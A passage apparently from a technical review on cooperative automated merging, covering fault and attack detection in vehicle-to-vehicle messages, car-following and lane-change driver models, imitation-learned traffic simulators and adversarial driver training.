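$$L = \|\tilde{p} - p\|^2 + \sum_j \|\hat{o}_j - o_j\|^2$$

where p̃ is the predicted fault probability for each neighbour, p is 1 for a real fault and 0 otherwise, ô is the corrected observation and o the true one. The critics also receive the true state during training.

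The table gives averages over six training runs. Every method except the one in the top row trained and drove with the fault-injecting agent.

| Method | Reward | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MADDPG, no faults | 0.30 | 11.3% |
| Plain MADDPG | −2.36 | 22.9% |
| OFT-MARL without the GRU | −1.07 | 15.1% |
| OFT-MARL | −0.38 | 12.5% |

Without the GRU, changes to how the critics and policies train produced three-quarters of the reduction in collisions. Fault detection accounts for the remaining 2.6 percentage points.

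In 69,456 judgements, the detector caught 95.8% of the faults and raised only 37 false alarms. But about 14% of those judgements concerned faulty observations, a far higher share than a working car should encounter. If one observation in 10,000 were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, a million judgements would produce about 96 correct alarms and 620 false ones.

The corrections cut the average position error from 9.10 m to 3.36 m and the speed error from 3.46 to 1.45 m/s. The remaining position error is still most of a car's length, and more than twenty times the 0.15 m that cooperative manoeuvres require.

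Shi and colleagues made the merging task hard on purpose, with varied starting speeds, strict following distances and cars that accelerate differently. Even without faults, an average of 11.3% of merges ended in a collision. The average with faults was 12.5%, but the two averages come from different methods, so comparing them understates the effect of faults. The team's best single OFT-MARL policy crashed in only 2.4% of fault-free runs. When they trained a new fault-injecting agent against it, it crashed in 10.1% of runs, about four times as often.

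### Voting on messages

When the suspect information arrives in messages, a car can compare messages from different senders. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) let an attacker change some of the messages without limit. Their defence trains a policy to act on its own observation and a small random subset of the messages, then chooses an action by vote at run time.

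Suppose there are nine agents, so each receives eight messages. Two of the eight are false, and the defence uses subsets of two messages.

1. The agent forms all 28 pairs of messages.
2. It runs the policy once on each pair, which gives 28 proposed actions.
3. It takes the most common action or, for a continuous action such as acceleration, the median.

Fifteen of the pairs contain only honest messages, and 13 contain at least one false one. An action with 14 or more votes must therefore have at least one vote from an honest pair. The agent can check whether this guarantee applies by counting the votes at every step, provided the assumed number of false messages is right.

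The median needs honest pairs to be in the majority. In general, with N agents, C false messages and subsets of size k, the condition is

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

It holds here, since 15 is more than 14, but fails with subsets of three, where only 20 of 56 are honest. Larger subsets give the policy more information but are more likely to include a false message.

Sun and colleagues tested this defence with nine agents gathering food and ten managing stock. With one or two false messages, the defended agents' reward stayed close to normal, even when a trained attacker chose the content. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Adversarial training was no better than no defence, because it could not prepare the agents for arbitrary changes to whole messages.

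The guarantee would not help in the four-car merge. It requires that fewer than half of the messages be false, and A receives only two, from B and C, so neither could be false. A third sender, such as a roadside unit, would let A tolerate one false message, but only if all three reported on the same cars.

A median can also be a bad compromise. Sun and colleagues point out that if honest messages lead to speeds of 40 or 50 mph, then 45 is also safe. But in a merge, some honest subsets might lead A to speed up and pass D, while others might lead it to brake and fall in behind. The median could put A alongside D as the ramp ends.

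### Plausibility checks

Receivers need to check whether a message's content is true, because a digital signature only verifies who sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. A European telecommunications standard, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), groups these checks by what the message conflicts with.

| The message conflicts with | Example |
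|---|---|
| Physical limits | A speed too high for that type of vehicle |
| The sender's earlier messages | A change of position that does not fit the reported speed |
| The map | A position inside a building |
| The receiver's own sensors | A position that lidar or radar contradicts |
| Other messages | Two cars claiming the same place |

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when cars act on messages without such checks. In traffic of 1,870 vehicles, 374 sent false data and 150 honest cars adjusted their speed in response to messages. False reports of speed and motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. In 17 of the 105, a car was acting on a false message at the time. These results are weak evidence of real crash rates, because the researchers ran each condition only once and the simulator's safe-speed check was off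 while cars were responding to messages.

In one of the collisions, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later. Comparing the reported speed with the car's successive positions should reveal an error this large.

Another sequence is harder to defend against. An attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating, and an honest car behind it began to move. That car truthfully broadcast its movement, and a second honest car accelerated in response. No plausibility check could have flagged the message that misled the second car, because it was true. Sun and Wang make the related point that filtering messages can't undo the harm a compromised teammate does by driving badly.

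Checks against the receiver's sensors cannot confirm the most valuable messages, which describe things those sensors can't detect, such as a car braking behind a truck. The in-vehicle system in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), for example, compares a reported position with lidar, radar and camera data. It passes unclear cases to a second tier that compares several vehicles, or quarantines them if it cannot reach that tier.

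Learned detectors can combine many clues at once. In *AttentionGuard*, Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, a network that relates all the readings in a sequence to each other, on simulated platoons of six or seven vehicles. The attackers added constant or growing errors, or falsified position, speed and acceleration together so that the values were physically consistent. The detector reached an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, of up to 0.95. However, the scores average over attacked and normal readings, and normal ones are far more common. With a decision every half second, the platoon-wide model found 93% of the attacked readings but also flagged 13% of the normal ones, so about a third of its alarms were false.

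### Slow drift, informed attackers and collusion

**Slow drift** is hard to detect with any check based on continuity. Shi and colleagues made one car's observation of another drift by 1 m in position and 0.4 m/s in speed per step. OFT-MARL flagged the fault three steps after it began, when the errors had reached 4 m and 1.6 m/s, and reduced them to 1.4 m and 0.36 m/s. Three steps is about a sixth of a typical merge in their simulator. Slower drift could go undetected for longer. For example, a detector that reacts only to jumps of more than 0.5 m would never react to an error that grows by 0.1 m per reading. At ten readings a second, that error would reach 5 m in five seconds.

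Attackers who know the detector can look for the errors it handles worst. Shi and colleagues trained one version of OFT-MARL with random faults only, then trained an adversary against the finished policy. The average reward fell from −0.14 to −5.72, below the −4.91 that plain MADDPG received when attacked the same way. The collision rate barely changed, so most of the lost reward probably came from delay. The detector gave no visible protection against an opponent it had not trained with. Training with the fault-injecting agent helped a great deal. When the researchers trained a new adversary against the best policy trained this way, the policy's reward fell only to −1.63.

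None of these adversaries was rewarded for avoiding detection, so a deliberately stealthy one might do better. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) describes attacks that leave the residual unchanged, and suggests varying how the detector calculates the residual so that attackers cannot plan around a fixed formula.

**Colluding senders** defeat a majority vote once they cast half the votes. A single attacker can do this by sending messages under several false identities, unless the security system prevents it. *SafeCoop* (2025) therefore supplements the vote by comparing each message with the receiving car's own observations and with the sender's previous message. These checks help when the receiver can observe the disputed part of the road.

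### When a real surprise looks like a fault

A driver who brakes hard for a child produces a sudden change in other cars' observations, and so does a failing sensor. It is unknown whether OFT-MARL can tell the two apart, because the experiments include no sudden braking. The "abrupt change" that Shi and colleagues tested was a fault in which one car's position suddenly appeared 6 m further forward, a jump no real car could make between readings a fraction of a second apart. The network flagged the fault immediately and estimated the car's position to within 0.8 m.

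They include no human drivers either. All four cars ran the same policy, so the low false-alarm rate shows only that the network had learned how that policy drives. In the drift test, the network rated a fault as increasingly likely because the other car appeared to keep accelerating when a car driving normally would not have. An impatient human driver might do the same. Shi and colleagues suggest adding information about driving habits in future work.

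A mistake here would be dangerous. Suppose D brakes at 8 m/s² and A's detector replaces the readings with an estimate that D is holding its speed. After one second, the estimate puts D 4 m too far forward and its speed 8 m/s too high. The same kind of error caused the collision between cars 2 and 4. OFT-MARL's policy still receives the original reading, so it could brake anyway. But during training, the readings that the network flagged were almost always wrong, so the policy has probably learned to discount them.

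Frequent readings help separate the two cases, because real braking changes a car's speed before it noticeably changes its position. They don't help against a false signal that is physically plausible. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing detectors. It includes normal, cautious and aggressive drivers and 15 attacks, one of which is feigned braking. The attacks were harder to detect than those in an earlier version of the dataset.

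Comparing A's observation with those of other cars is a better test. If D really brakes, B and C should detect it too, whereas a fault in A's lidar affects only A. But the comparison takes time, because hard braking changes D's speed by only 0.8 m/s in the 100 ms between messages, which sensor noise may hide. The comparison also fails if A is the only car that can see D.

Some standard checks could flag real emergency warnings as false. One of ETSI's example checks treats an emergency-braking warning as suspect if the sender's last message, up to half a second earlier, showed it accelerating. A warning from a car that was speeding up when a child ran out would fail that check. The standard covers reports to a central authority, so a failed check does not by itself make the receiving car ignore the warning. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) advises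 against treating a single failure as proof of misbehaviour and recommends evaluating a sender over time, but also notes that urgent warnings must be judged in real time.

False alarms can also harm honest senders. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a check that compares a sender's claimed position with the distance implied by its radio signal. The check drops a suspect report but leaves the sender's trust score unchanged. The designers rejected a version that lowered the score, because noise made honest cars fail the check. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) warns that when cars share sensor data, one that misses an object others have reported may itself be reported as malicious.

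Since A often can't tell in time whether the original or the corrected reading is right, it could act on whichever is more dangerous. That would protect A when D really brakes, but it would also make A brake at many false alarms. The cars behind would then brake too, as they did in Shi and colleagues' merge.

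## Why human drivers are hard to predict

Car A can distinguish a faulty reading from unusual driving only if it can roughly predict what the human in car D would normally do. The simulator in which A trains must also simulate that normal behavior. Both rely on a driver model, which can be a formula with a few parameters or a network trained on recorded traffic.

### Two formulas that stand in for people

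The usual formula for speeding up and braking is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It takes the car's speed v, the gap s to the car in front and the closing speed Δv, and gives an acceleration:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

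On an empty road, only the first two terms in the brackets matter. The car pulls away with its maximum acceleration a and eases off as it nears the desired speed v₀. The third term brakes the car and grows quickly once the gap is shorter than the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is the sum of the distance s₀ that the driver keeps at a standstill, the distance the car covers in the driver's preferred headway of T seconds, and a margin for closing in on the car ahead. The margin is smaller for drivers who are comfortable with hard braking (a large b).

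Suppose D is travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m behind a car that is 2 m/s slower. D's desired speed is 30 m/s, the standstill gap is 2 m, the maximum acceleration is 1 m/s² and comfortable braking is 1.5 m/s². With a headway of 1 second, the desired gap is 38.3 m and D brakes at about 0.4 m/s². With a headway of 2 seconds, the desired gap is 58.3 m and D brakes at about 2.0 m/s². After two seconds of braking at those rates, the two versions of D would be about 3 m apart.

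No sensor measures T. A could estimate it by watching D follow another car at a steady speed, since the formula gives a steady gap of 25 m for the first driver and 47 m for the second. But this works only if D settles into steady following while A is watching, and A may have only a few seconds before the ramp ends.

For lane changes, simulators often use a companion rule called MOBIL (minimising overall braking induced by lane changes), which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) describe in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. The change must not force the new follower to brake harder than about 4 m/s². If the driver is changing lanes by choice, it must also be worthwhile:

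$$\tilde{a}_c - a_c + p\,\big[(\tilde{a}_n - a_n) + (\tilde{a}_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a$$

Each bracket compares an acceleration after the lane change (with a tilde) to the one before, for the driver (c), the new follower (n) and the old follower (o). The politeness p sets how much the followers' accelerations count, and the threshold Δa, typically 0.2 m/s², prevents changes for a trivial gain. If a change would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.3 m/s² and lower the new follower's by 1 m/s², a driver with p = 0 changes lanes. With p = 0.2, the total is only 0.1 m/s² and the driver stays. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* points out that politeness can also make a slow driver move over for a "pushy" one behind, because the old follower's gain counts too.

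D cannot let A in under either formula. The IDM responds only to the car directly ahead, so a simulated D ignores A on the ramp until A is in D's lane, unless the simulator adds a yielding rule.

### Differences between drivers and within one driver

Kesting and colleagues suggest IDM parameter values for three driving styles. The table shows each style in the scene above, at 20 m/s with a 35 m gap closing at 2 m/s.

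| Style | Desired speed | Headway | Standstill gap | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 4 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | Brakes at 2.2 m/s² |
| Normal | 120 km/h | 1.5 s | 2 m | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | Brakes at 1.0 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 140 km/h | 1.0 s | 1 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.5 m/s² |

These types are illustrative, but real drivers also vary a good deal. In *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) fitted the IDM separately to 42 drivers, using 50 stretches of car-following per driver. On stretches left out of the fitting, the simulated gap was typically off by 19%. When they used parameters fitted to another driver, the error rose to 31%, and five simulated cars crashed. For a 35 m gap, those errors are about 7 m and 11 m. The stretches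 lasted 25 seconds on average, so the error over the few seconds of a merge should be smaller.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much it helps to know the driver. If A knows nothing about D, it can assume an average driver, which is a better guess than a randomly chosen one. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this fairer comparison in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, a simulator study of 63 people. The middle 80% of drivers settled at time gaps ranging from 1.0 to 2.4 seconds. Yet fitting a separate headway for each driver reduced the error on new stretches only from 0.352 to 0.339, and the prediction improved for 27 of 49 drivers.

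Human drivers are hard to predict because they are inconsistent. Differences between drivers accounted for 16% of the variation in preferred headway, differences between drives by the same person for 29%, and differences between episodes within one drive for 55%. Some of that 55% is estimation error, because an episode could be as short as 15 seconds. With episodes of at least 30 seconds, the share within a drive fell to 38% and the share between drivers rose to 37%. Averages over a whole drive are steadier, with differences between drivers explaining more than half the variation in the main driving measures, but a driver who consistently follows closely on average can still be hard to predict at the next ramp.

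Some of the inconsistency follows a pattern. Kesting and colleagues model frustration by letting the headway grow by up to 80% in a traffic jam as the driver adapts over about five minutes, so a normal driver's 1.5 seconds would become up to 2.7. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) reports errors of 11 to 30% and attributes a large part of them to driving styles that change over time. It also attributes some of the error to anticipation, since people look further ahead than the next car, which simple formulas don't account for.

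The spread of headways is also lopsided. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) found that recorded headways fit a bell curve with a long tail of unusually large values, and that the tail changes with speed. A simulator that adds bell-shaped noise to an average driver will miss that tail.

Even perfect measurements of a driver's habits would not be enough to predict how that driver moves. Zhu and colleagues observed an average headway of 1.80 seconds, but the IDM reproduced the same drivers' movements best with a headway of 0.88 seconds. Across drivers, the observed and fitted values were only moderately correlated (0.44). The fitted value partly compensates for whatever the IDM leaves out.

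### Several plausible next moves

Small differences between drivers can also lead to opposite decisions. Kesting and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 50 km/h when a traffic light 50 m ahead turns amber. Stopping would initially require braking at 3.6 m/s². A driver who accepts at most 2 m/s² drives on and one who accepts 4 m/s² stops, but the two look the same until the brake lights come on.

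Predicting D's average acceleration does not help A. Suppose D is equally likely to brake at 2 m/s² to let A in or to accelerate at 1 m/s² to close the gap. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is braking at 0.5 m/s², which D will not do in either case. After three seconds, that prediction is wrong about D's position by almost 7 m, whichever choice D makes. A needs to predict both possibilities and their probabilities, and then has to choose an action that is acceptable under either.

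Watching D for longer would narrow the possibilities, but there is often no time. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) consider it almost impossible to infer a driver's selfishness or aggressiveness during a short encounter. They add that drivers change their behaviour in response to other cars, so an estimate can be out of date by the time A uses it.

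### Lapses, rule-breaking and events missing from the data

The standard formulas describe drivers who always pay attention. If stopping for an obstacle requires a deceleration of 2 m/s² and the driver's comfortable limit is 1.5 m/s², a car using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brakes at about 2.7 m/s² to regain control. Because they brake harder than necessary in such situations, IDM cars rarely crash. Kesting and colleagues acknowledge that such models assume rational drivers, and that crashes in these simulations neither explain nor predict real ones.

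Fitting a model to data can strengthen this bias. None of the stretches that Zhu and colleagues recorded contained a collision, so they added a large penalty for any parameter values that produced one. This is standard practice and sensible for studying traffic flow, but it produces simulated drivers who are never distracted by their phones.

*Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) models distraction. It fits a car-following formula to 277 stretches of simulated city driving by people who were talking on the phone, and tests it on another 119. But the formula needs information about the driver's condition as well as the car's movements, and A cannot observe whether D is on the phone. Rule-breaking poses a similar problem. Kesting and colleagues suggest a "disobedience factor" for drivers who exceed the speed limit. Adding it takes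 one line of code, but setting it requires data on how often people disobey and when.

Drivers are harder to predict in emergencies because they may behave differently. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study that fitted four car-following models to each driver and then staged an emergency that briefly shocked the drivers. All four models underestimated how hard people braked. In their own data, braking harder than 3 m/s² took up only 1.1% of close-following time. Their method also ended an episode whenever another car cut in, so the fitted model doesn't include how drivers react to a cut-in, such as A merging in front of D.

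Larger datasets only partly solve the problem of rare events. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which many learned driver models use, has about 487,000 training scenes of 9.1 seconds each. That is at most 51 days of driving, or less than 50,000 km for the recording cars at an average of 40 km/h. Counting ten other moving cars per scene raises the total to about half a million kilometres. An event that happens once in a million kilometres would probably still be missing from the dataset.

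Driving simulators can stage rare events, but they don't reproduce how often those events happen on real roads. In roughly 3,000 km of simulated driving, 63 participants had 113 near-collisions with the vehicle ahead, and 44% of these coincided with contact. That rate is far higher than on real motorways. The participants wore virtual-reality headsets, which tend to make distances look shorter than they are, and a crash could not injure them.

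### Drivers who adapt to automated cars

Human drivers may also treat automated cars differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymo cars and 9.57 m for the human-driven ones. People may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may be correctly judging its braking to be reliable.

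The shorter gaps ahead of Waymo cars are good evidence that these encounters differ from those between human drivers, but weaker evidence that people take advantage of the Waymo cars, because a difference in speed could also explain them. Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo car were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when they cut in ahead of a human driver. A car pulling away at 6.9 km/h adds almost 2 m to the gap every second, so its driver can safely accept a shorter one. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared cases with similar speeds for the car behind, but they did not match the difference in speed between the two cars. Gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%).

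Chen, Jiang and colleagues show how easily the effect of a change in traffic can be mistaken for drivers adapting. As the share of automated trucks in their simulator rose from 20% to 80%, participants spent less of their following time at gaps below 1.5 seconds (18.1%, down from 28.5%). They kept larger gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every share of automated trucks, and with more trucks on the road they followed trucks more often. Their gaps behind a given type of vehicle did not change, so the drop is not evidence that automation made them more careful. Participants also had little time to learn new habits, since each completed only four eight-minute drives.

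Studies fairly consistently report that people keep shorter headways when following automated cars, but findings differ on how smoothly people drive behind them. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes earlier findings of lower volatility, while Alhuraish and colleagues describe a finding of higher volatility. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) warn that differences in road setting, data source and fitting method can be mistaken for differences between human and automated vehicles.

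It seems clearer that people respond to what the automated car does. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) fitted each driver's acceleration in a driving simulator as a linear function of both cars' movements. The responses differed significantly depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or reacted to the driver. A new policy for A and C can therefore change how D behaves, making recordings collected around the old policy a poorer guide to D's behaviour.

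### Learning a driver from recordings

Imitation learning replaces the formula with a network that copies recorded drivers. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

where sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the human did in it, and ℓ is a penalty for doing something else. For continuous actions such as acceleration, Rahmani and colleagues give squared error as the typical penalty. This leads straight to the averaging problem above, so many recent models predict probabilities for a set of short movements and draw one at random.

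A model can do well on this loss and still drive badly. Each situation in the recordings follows from a human driver's previous action, but once the model is driving, each situation follows from its own. If it drifts slightly toward the lane marking, it is in a position that few recorded drivers were in, so its next action is less reliable. The grid robots that imitated a finished policy failed for the same reason.

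If a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never recovers from the first one, it spends on average about εn²/2 of n steps in unfamiliar situations. With one mistake per 1,000 steps and a drive of 80 steps (eight seconds at ten steps a second), that is about 3 steps, compared with 0.08 for a model that recovers immediately. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second. Developers can reduce the problem with *closed-loop* training, in which the model drives during training and learns from the situations its own driving leads to.

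Closed-loop training does not help the model react correctly to manoeuvres that are missing from the recordings. Suppose that in the data, cars on the ramp nearly always move over just as the car behind slows down. The car behind may be slowing because of the merge, or the merging driver may have waited for it to slow. Both explanations fit the recordings, but they lead to different predictions when A starts to merge without waiting. If the model has learned that D always slows when a car moves over, A will learn in simulation that it can push in. The model may also be wrong about how other drivers respond when C deliberately opens a gap behind D, because human drivers rarely coordinate like that and the recordings contain few examples.

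### What the realism score measures

The best-known comparison of learned driver models is *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). In this test, as *TerraZero* (2026) describes it, a model receives the first 1.1 seconds of a 9.1-second recording and produces 32 simulations of the remaining 8 seconds, for up to 128 road users.

The score estimates how probable the real outcome was according to the simulations. As *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains, it does so by sorting the simulated values into histograms. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall into the same bin as the recorded speed, the estimated likelihood is about 0.25. There are nine such measures in the basic version:

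- speed, acceleration, and their two equivalents for turning,
- collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision,
- leaving the road, and distance to its edge.

The 2025 version also counts red-light violations. The overall score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, with extra weight on collisions because, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes, they are critical for safety. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers are unpredictable and it would have to spread its probability over several outcomes, only one of which happens.

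*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists results on Waymo's current sim agents leaderboard, which uses the 2025 version of the score. SMART-R1, an imitation model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), scored 0.786. A baseline in which everyone keeps a constant velocity scored 0.399. The 2026 paper's model scored 0.715 and fell furthest behind on collisions and leaving the road, which is consistent with errors accumulating over the eight-second simulation. Even its closest simulated future differed from what happened by 1.8 m on average.

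A higher score does not necessarily mean better driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model scored 0.755 and a policy trained mainly against copies of itself (self-play) scored 0.725, although the imitation model collided more often and completed fewer of its trips. The score rewards resemblance to the recordings across all its measures combined, so realistic speeds can offset some unrealistic crashes. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) points out that in longer simulations, models that never add new cars end up with emptier roads, which inflates their safety scores because there are fewer chances to collide.

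The score's main limitation for training a merging policy is that it compares simulations only with what actually happened. The recordings can't show how D would have responded if C had braked, so a model can score well and still predict that response incorrectly.

### Drivers as players in a game

Game-theoretic models try to predict how drivers will react to new manoeuvres based on what those drivers want. In these models, each driver chooses the action with the highest reward, given what the others do. The reward might favour progress and comfort, with a large penalty for a crash. If C brakes, the model recalculates D's best action, even if no recording contains that situation.

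Schwarting and colleagues (2019) brought *social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology, into such models. It describes how much weight people give to others as an angle φ. Valiente and colleagues write the reward as

$$R = \cos\varphi \; r_{own} + \sin\varphi \; r_{others}$$

A driver with an angle φ of 0° is purely selfish, and one with an angle of 90° is purely altruistic. Suppose D loses 2 units of reward by letting A in, and the other cars gain 3. D prefers to yield if 3 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which holds above about 34°, so a driver at 30° closes the gap and a driver at 40° opens it. The angle is easier to interpret than a network's weights, but A cannot observe it either. Valiente and colleagues treat selfishness and aggressiveness as separate traits, since an aggressive driver need not be selfish. They set the angle for the automated cars and do not rely on humans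 to cooperate.

Even knowing every driver's reward isn't always enough to predict what they will do. At the ramp, it is an equilibrium for either A or D to go first while the other yields, because neither gains by changing alone. So two perfectly rational drivers can crash because each expects the other to yield.

People are not perfectly rational either, and models of *bounded reasoning* limit how far they think ahead. In a level-k model, a level-0 driver just carries on, a level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver, and a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver. At the ramp, level-1 drivers yield because they expect the other car to carry on, and level-2 drivers go because they expect it to yield. One extra step of reasoning reverses the prediction. A softer version lets drivers make mistakes, with better actions being more likely:

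$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

If yielding is worth 8 to D and going is worth 7, D yields 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 5. A can plan with these probabilities, but their accuracy depends on the assumed rewards and β.

### Simple models or learned ones

The IDM is still used after 25 years, with good reason. It had the lowest error on new data of the five formulas that Zhu and colleagues compared. It also never crashed when its parameters came from the driver it was simulating, while two of the others crashed 40 and 50 times. It reproduces the stop-and-go waves that travel backwards along real motorways at about 15 km/h. Zhu and colleagues cite an argument that errors of 15 to 25% are probably unavoidable for any car-following model because drivers are partly random. If so, a much larger model would be little better at predicting how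 one car follows another.

Simple models are also easier to experiment with. A developer can lower D's headway from 2 seconds to 1 and find the value at which the merge starts to fail. A neural network has no headway setting to change unless someone builds one in. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the rule-based simulator SUMO, which has far fewer parameters than the learned models, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the realism test.

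The case for learned models is strongest where drivers negotiate, because these models can take in the whole scene, including a car on the ramp, and can represent that D sometimes yields and sometimes doesn't. Rahmani and colleagues argue that the IDM and MOBIL capture traffic as a whole but struggle to reproduce the full range of individual behaviour. That range matters more in a merge than average behaviour does.

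A merging policy can exploit the weaknesses of either kind of simulated driver. IDM drivers always brake in time, so a policy trained among them may learn that forcing its way in is safe. It can learn the same thing from a network that has learned the wrong cause for D's slowing. Testing the policy against both kinds would expose some of these habits, but not whether it relies on D paying attention, because the IDM formula assumes that drivers pay attention and the recordings contain few who failed to look.

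## Training with many kinds of human driver

A policy trained among many different simulated drivers is less likely to depend on any one driver's habits. No simulator can include every real driver, so the policy should be judged by how it performs among drivers absent from its training.

### Drawing each driver's habits at random

The simplest way to add variety is to keep one driver model and change its parameters.

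1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a headway, a politeness and a braking limit for every human-driven car. Car D might have a headway of 0.8 seconds in one episode and 2.3 in the next.
2. The automated cars drive the episode with no access to these values.
3. After many episodes, training adjusts the policy to raise the average return:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\psi \sim P}\big[R(\pi_\theta, \psi)\big]$$

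where ψ is one draw of the parameters and P is the distribution it comes from.

Because training maximises an average, the choice of P can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose A gains 1 unit of reward by pushing into the gap when D is patient and loses 40 when D is aggressive. If 2% of drivers are aggressive, pushing in gains 0.18 on average, so training favours it. If 5% are aggressive, pushing in loses 1.05 on average, so training favours waiting. A developer may therefore want a higher proportion of aggressive drivers in the simulator than on the road.

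In 2022, Valiente and colleagues measured how well such training transfers between driver types. Four automated cars shared a motorway with 18 human-driven ones, and a human-driven car had to merge or exit. The automated cars' reward included other vehicles' progress, weighted by the social value orientation angle, with nearby vehicles counting for more than distant ones. The reward also included a bonus when the human-driven car completed its manoeuvre. Training updated one automated car's policy while the other three cars' policies stayed fixed, then copied the new policy to those three.

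The human drivers followed the IDM and MOBIL models with conservative, moderate or aggressive settings, which had headways of 3, 1 and 0.5 seconds. Valiente and colleagues trained separate teams of automated cars among each type of driver and among an equal mix, then tested every team with every type. Teams trained among conservative drivers did worst among aggressive ones. The researchers suggest that conservative drivers make room by themselves, so the automated cars learned to rely on them to do it. Among aggressive drivers, an automated car has to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it. Training among moderate or mixed drivers transferred best. The advantage of cars that weighed others' interests over selfish cars also grew as the human drivers became more aggressive.

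All the test drivers were scripted and used the same three settings as the training drivers. The result therefore shows transfer along a single scale, from timid to pushy. The pushy end is unrealistic, because the aggressive drivers' "comfortable" braking is 12 m/s², while a car on a dry road can brake at only about 8 m/s². Widening the range of parameters also can't produce a driver who fails to look.

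### Drivers trained as opponents

Random draws seldom produce the driver who would cause the most trouble at a particular moment. Developers can instead train an adversary to make D drive in ways that cause trouble, much as they train adversaries to choose harmful observations. In this case, A's observations stay accurate.

An opponent with no limits would simply ram A, which teaches A nothing useful. One way to keep it plausible is to charge it for unusual behaviour:

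$$r_D = h - \lambda \log \frac{1}{p(a)}$$

where h is the harm to A, p(a) is the probability that an ordinary driver model gives to D's action, and λ sets the price of being unusual.

Suppose D can either close the gap, which makes A abort the merge (a harm of 5), or ram A (a harm of 10). Under the driver model, the probability of closing the gap is 10% and of ramming is 0.001%. With λ = 1, the opponent scores 2.7 for closing the gap and −1.5 for ramming, so it closes the gap. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 4.8 and 8.8, so it rams A.

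Training then alternates between the two sides:

1. D's policy starts as a copy of the driver model.
2. With A's policy fixed, D trains to earn more of the reward above.
3. With D's policy fixed, A trains among a mixture of ordinary drivers, the current opponent and earlier versions of it.
4. The process repeats.

As in training against perturbed observations, the ordinary cases keep A from learning just to wait on the ramp. Training against earlier opponents too helps A remember how to handle them. Developers can also count only the collisions that A could have avoided, so that the opponent learns to expose A's mistakes instead of creating situations in which a crash is unavoidable.

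The limit on the opponent depends on the driver model, so behaviour the model misses is also missing from A's training. If the model gives almost no probability to a driver drifting across the lane marking while reading a message, the opponent incurs a very large penalty for doing so, and A never practises for it.

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) balances rewards in a related way to create dangerous encounters in the CARLA simulator. Vehicles and pedestrians are trained to choose their accelerations with a weighted sum of three rewards, so that no single aim dominates.

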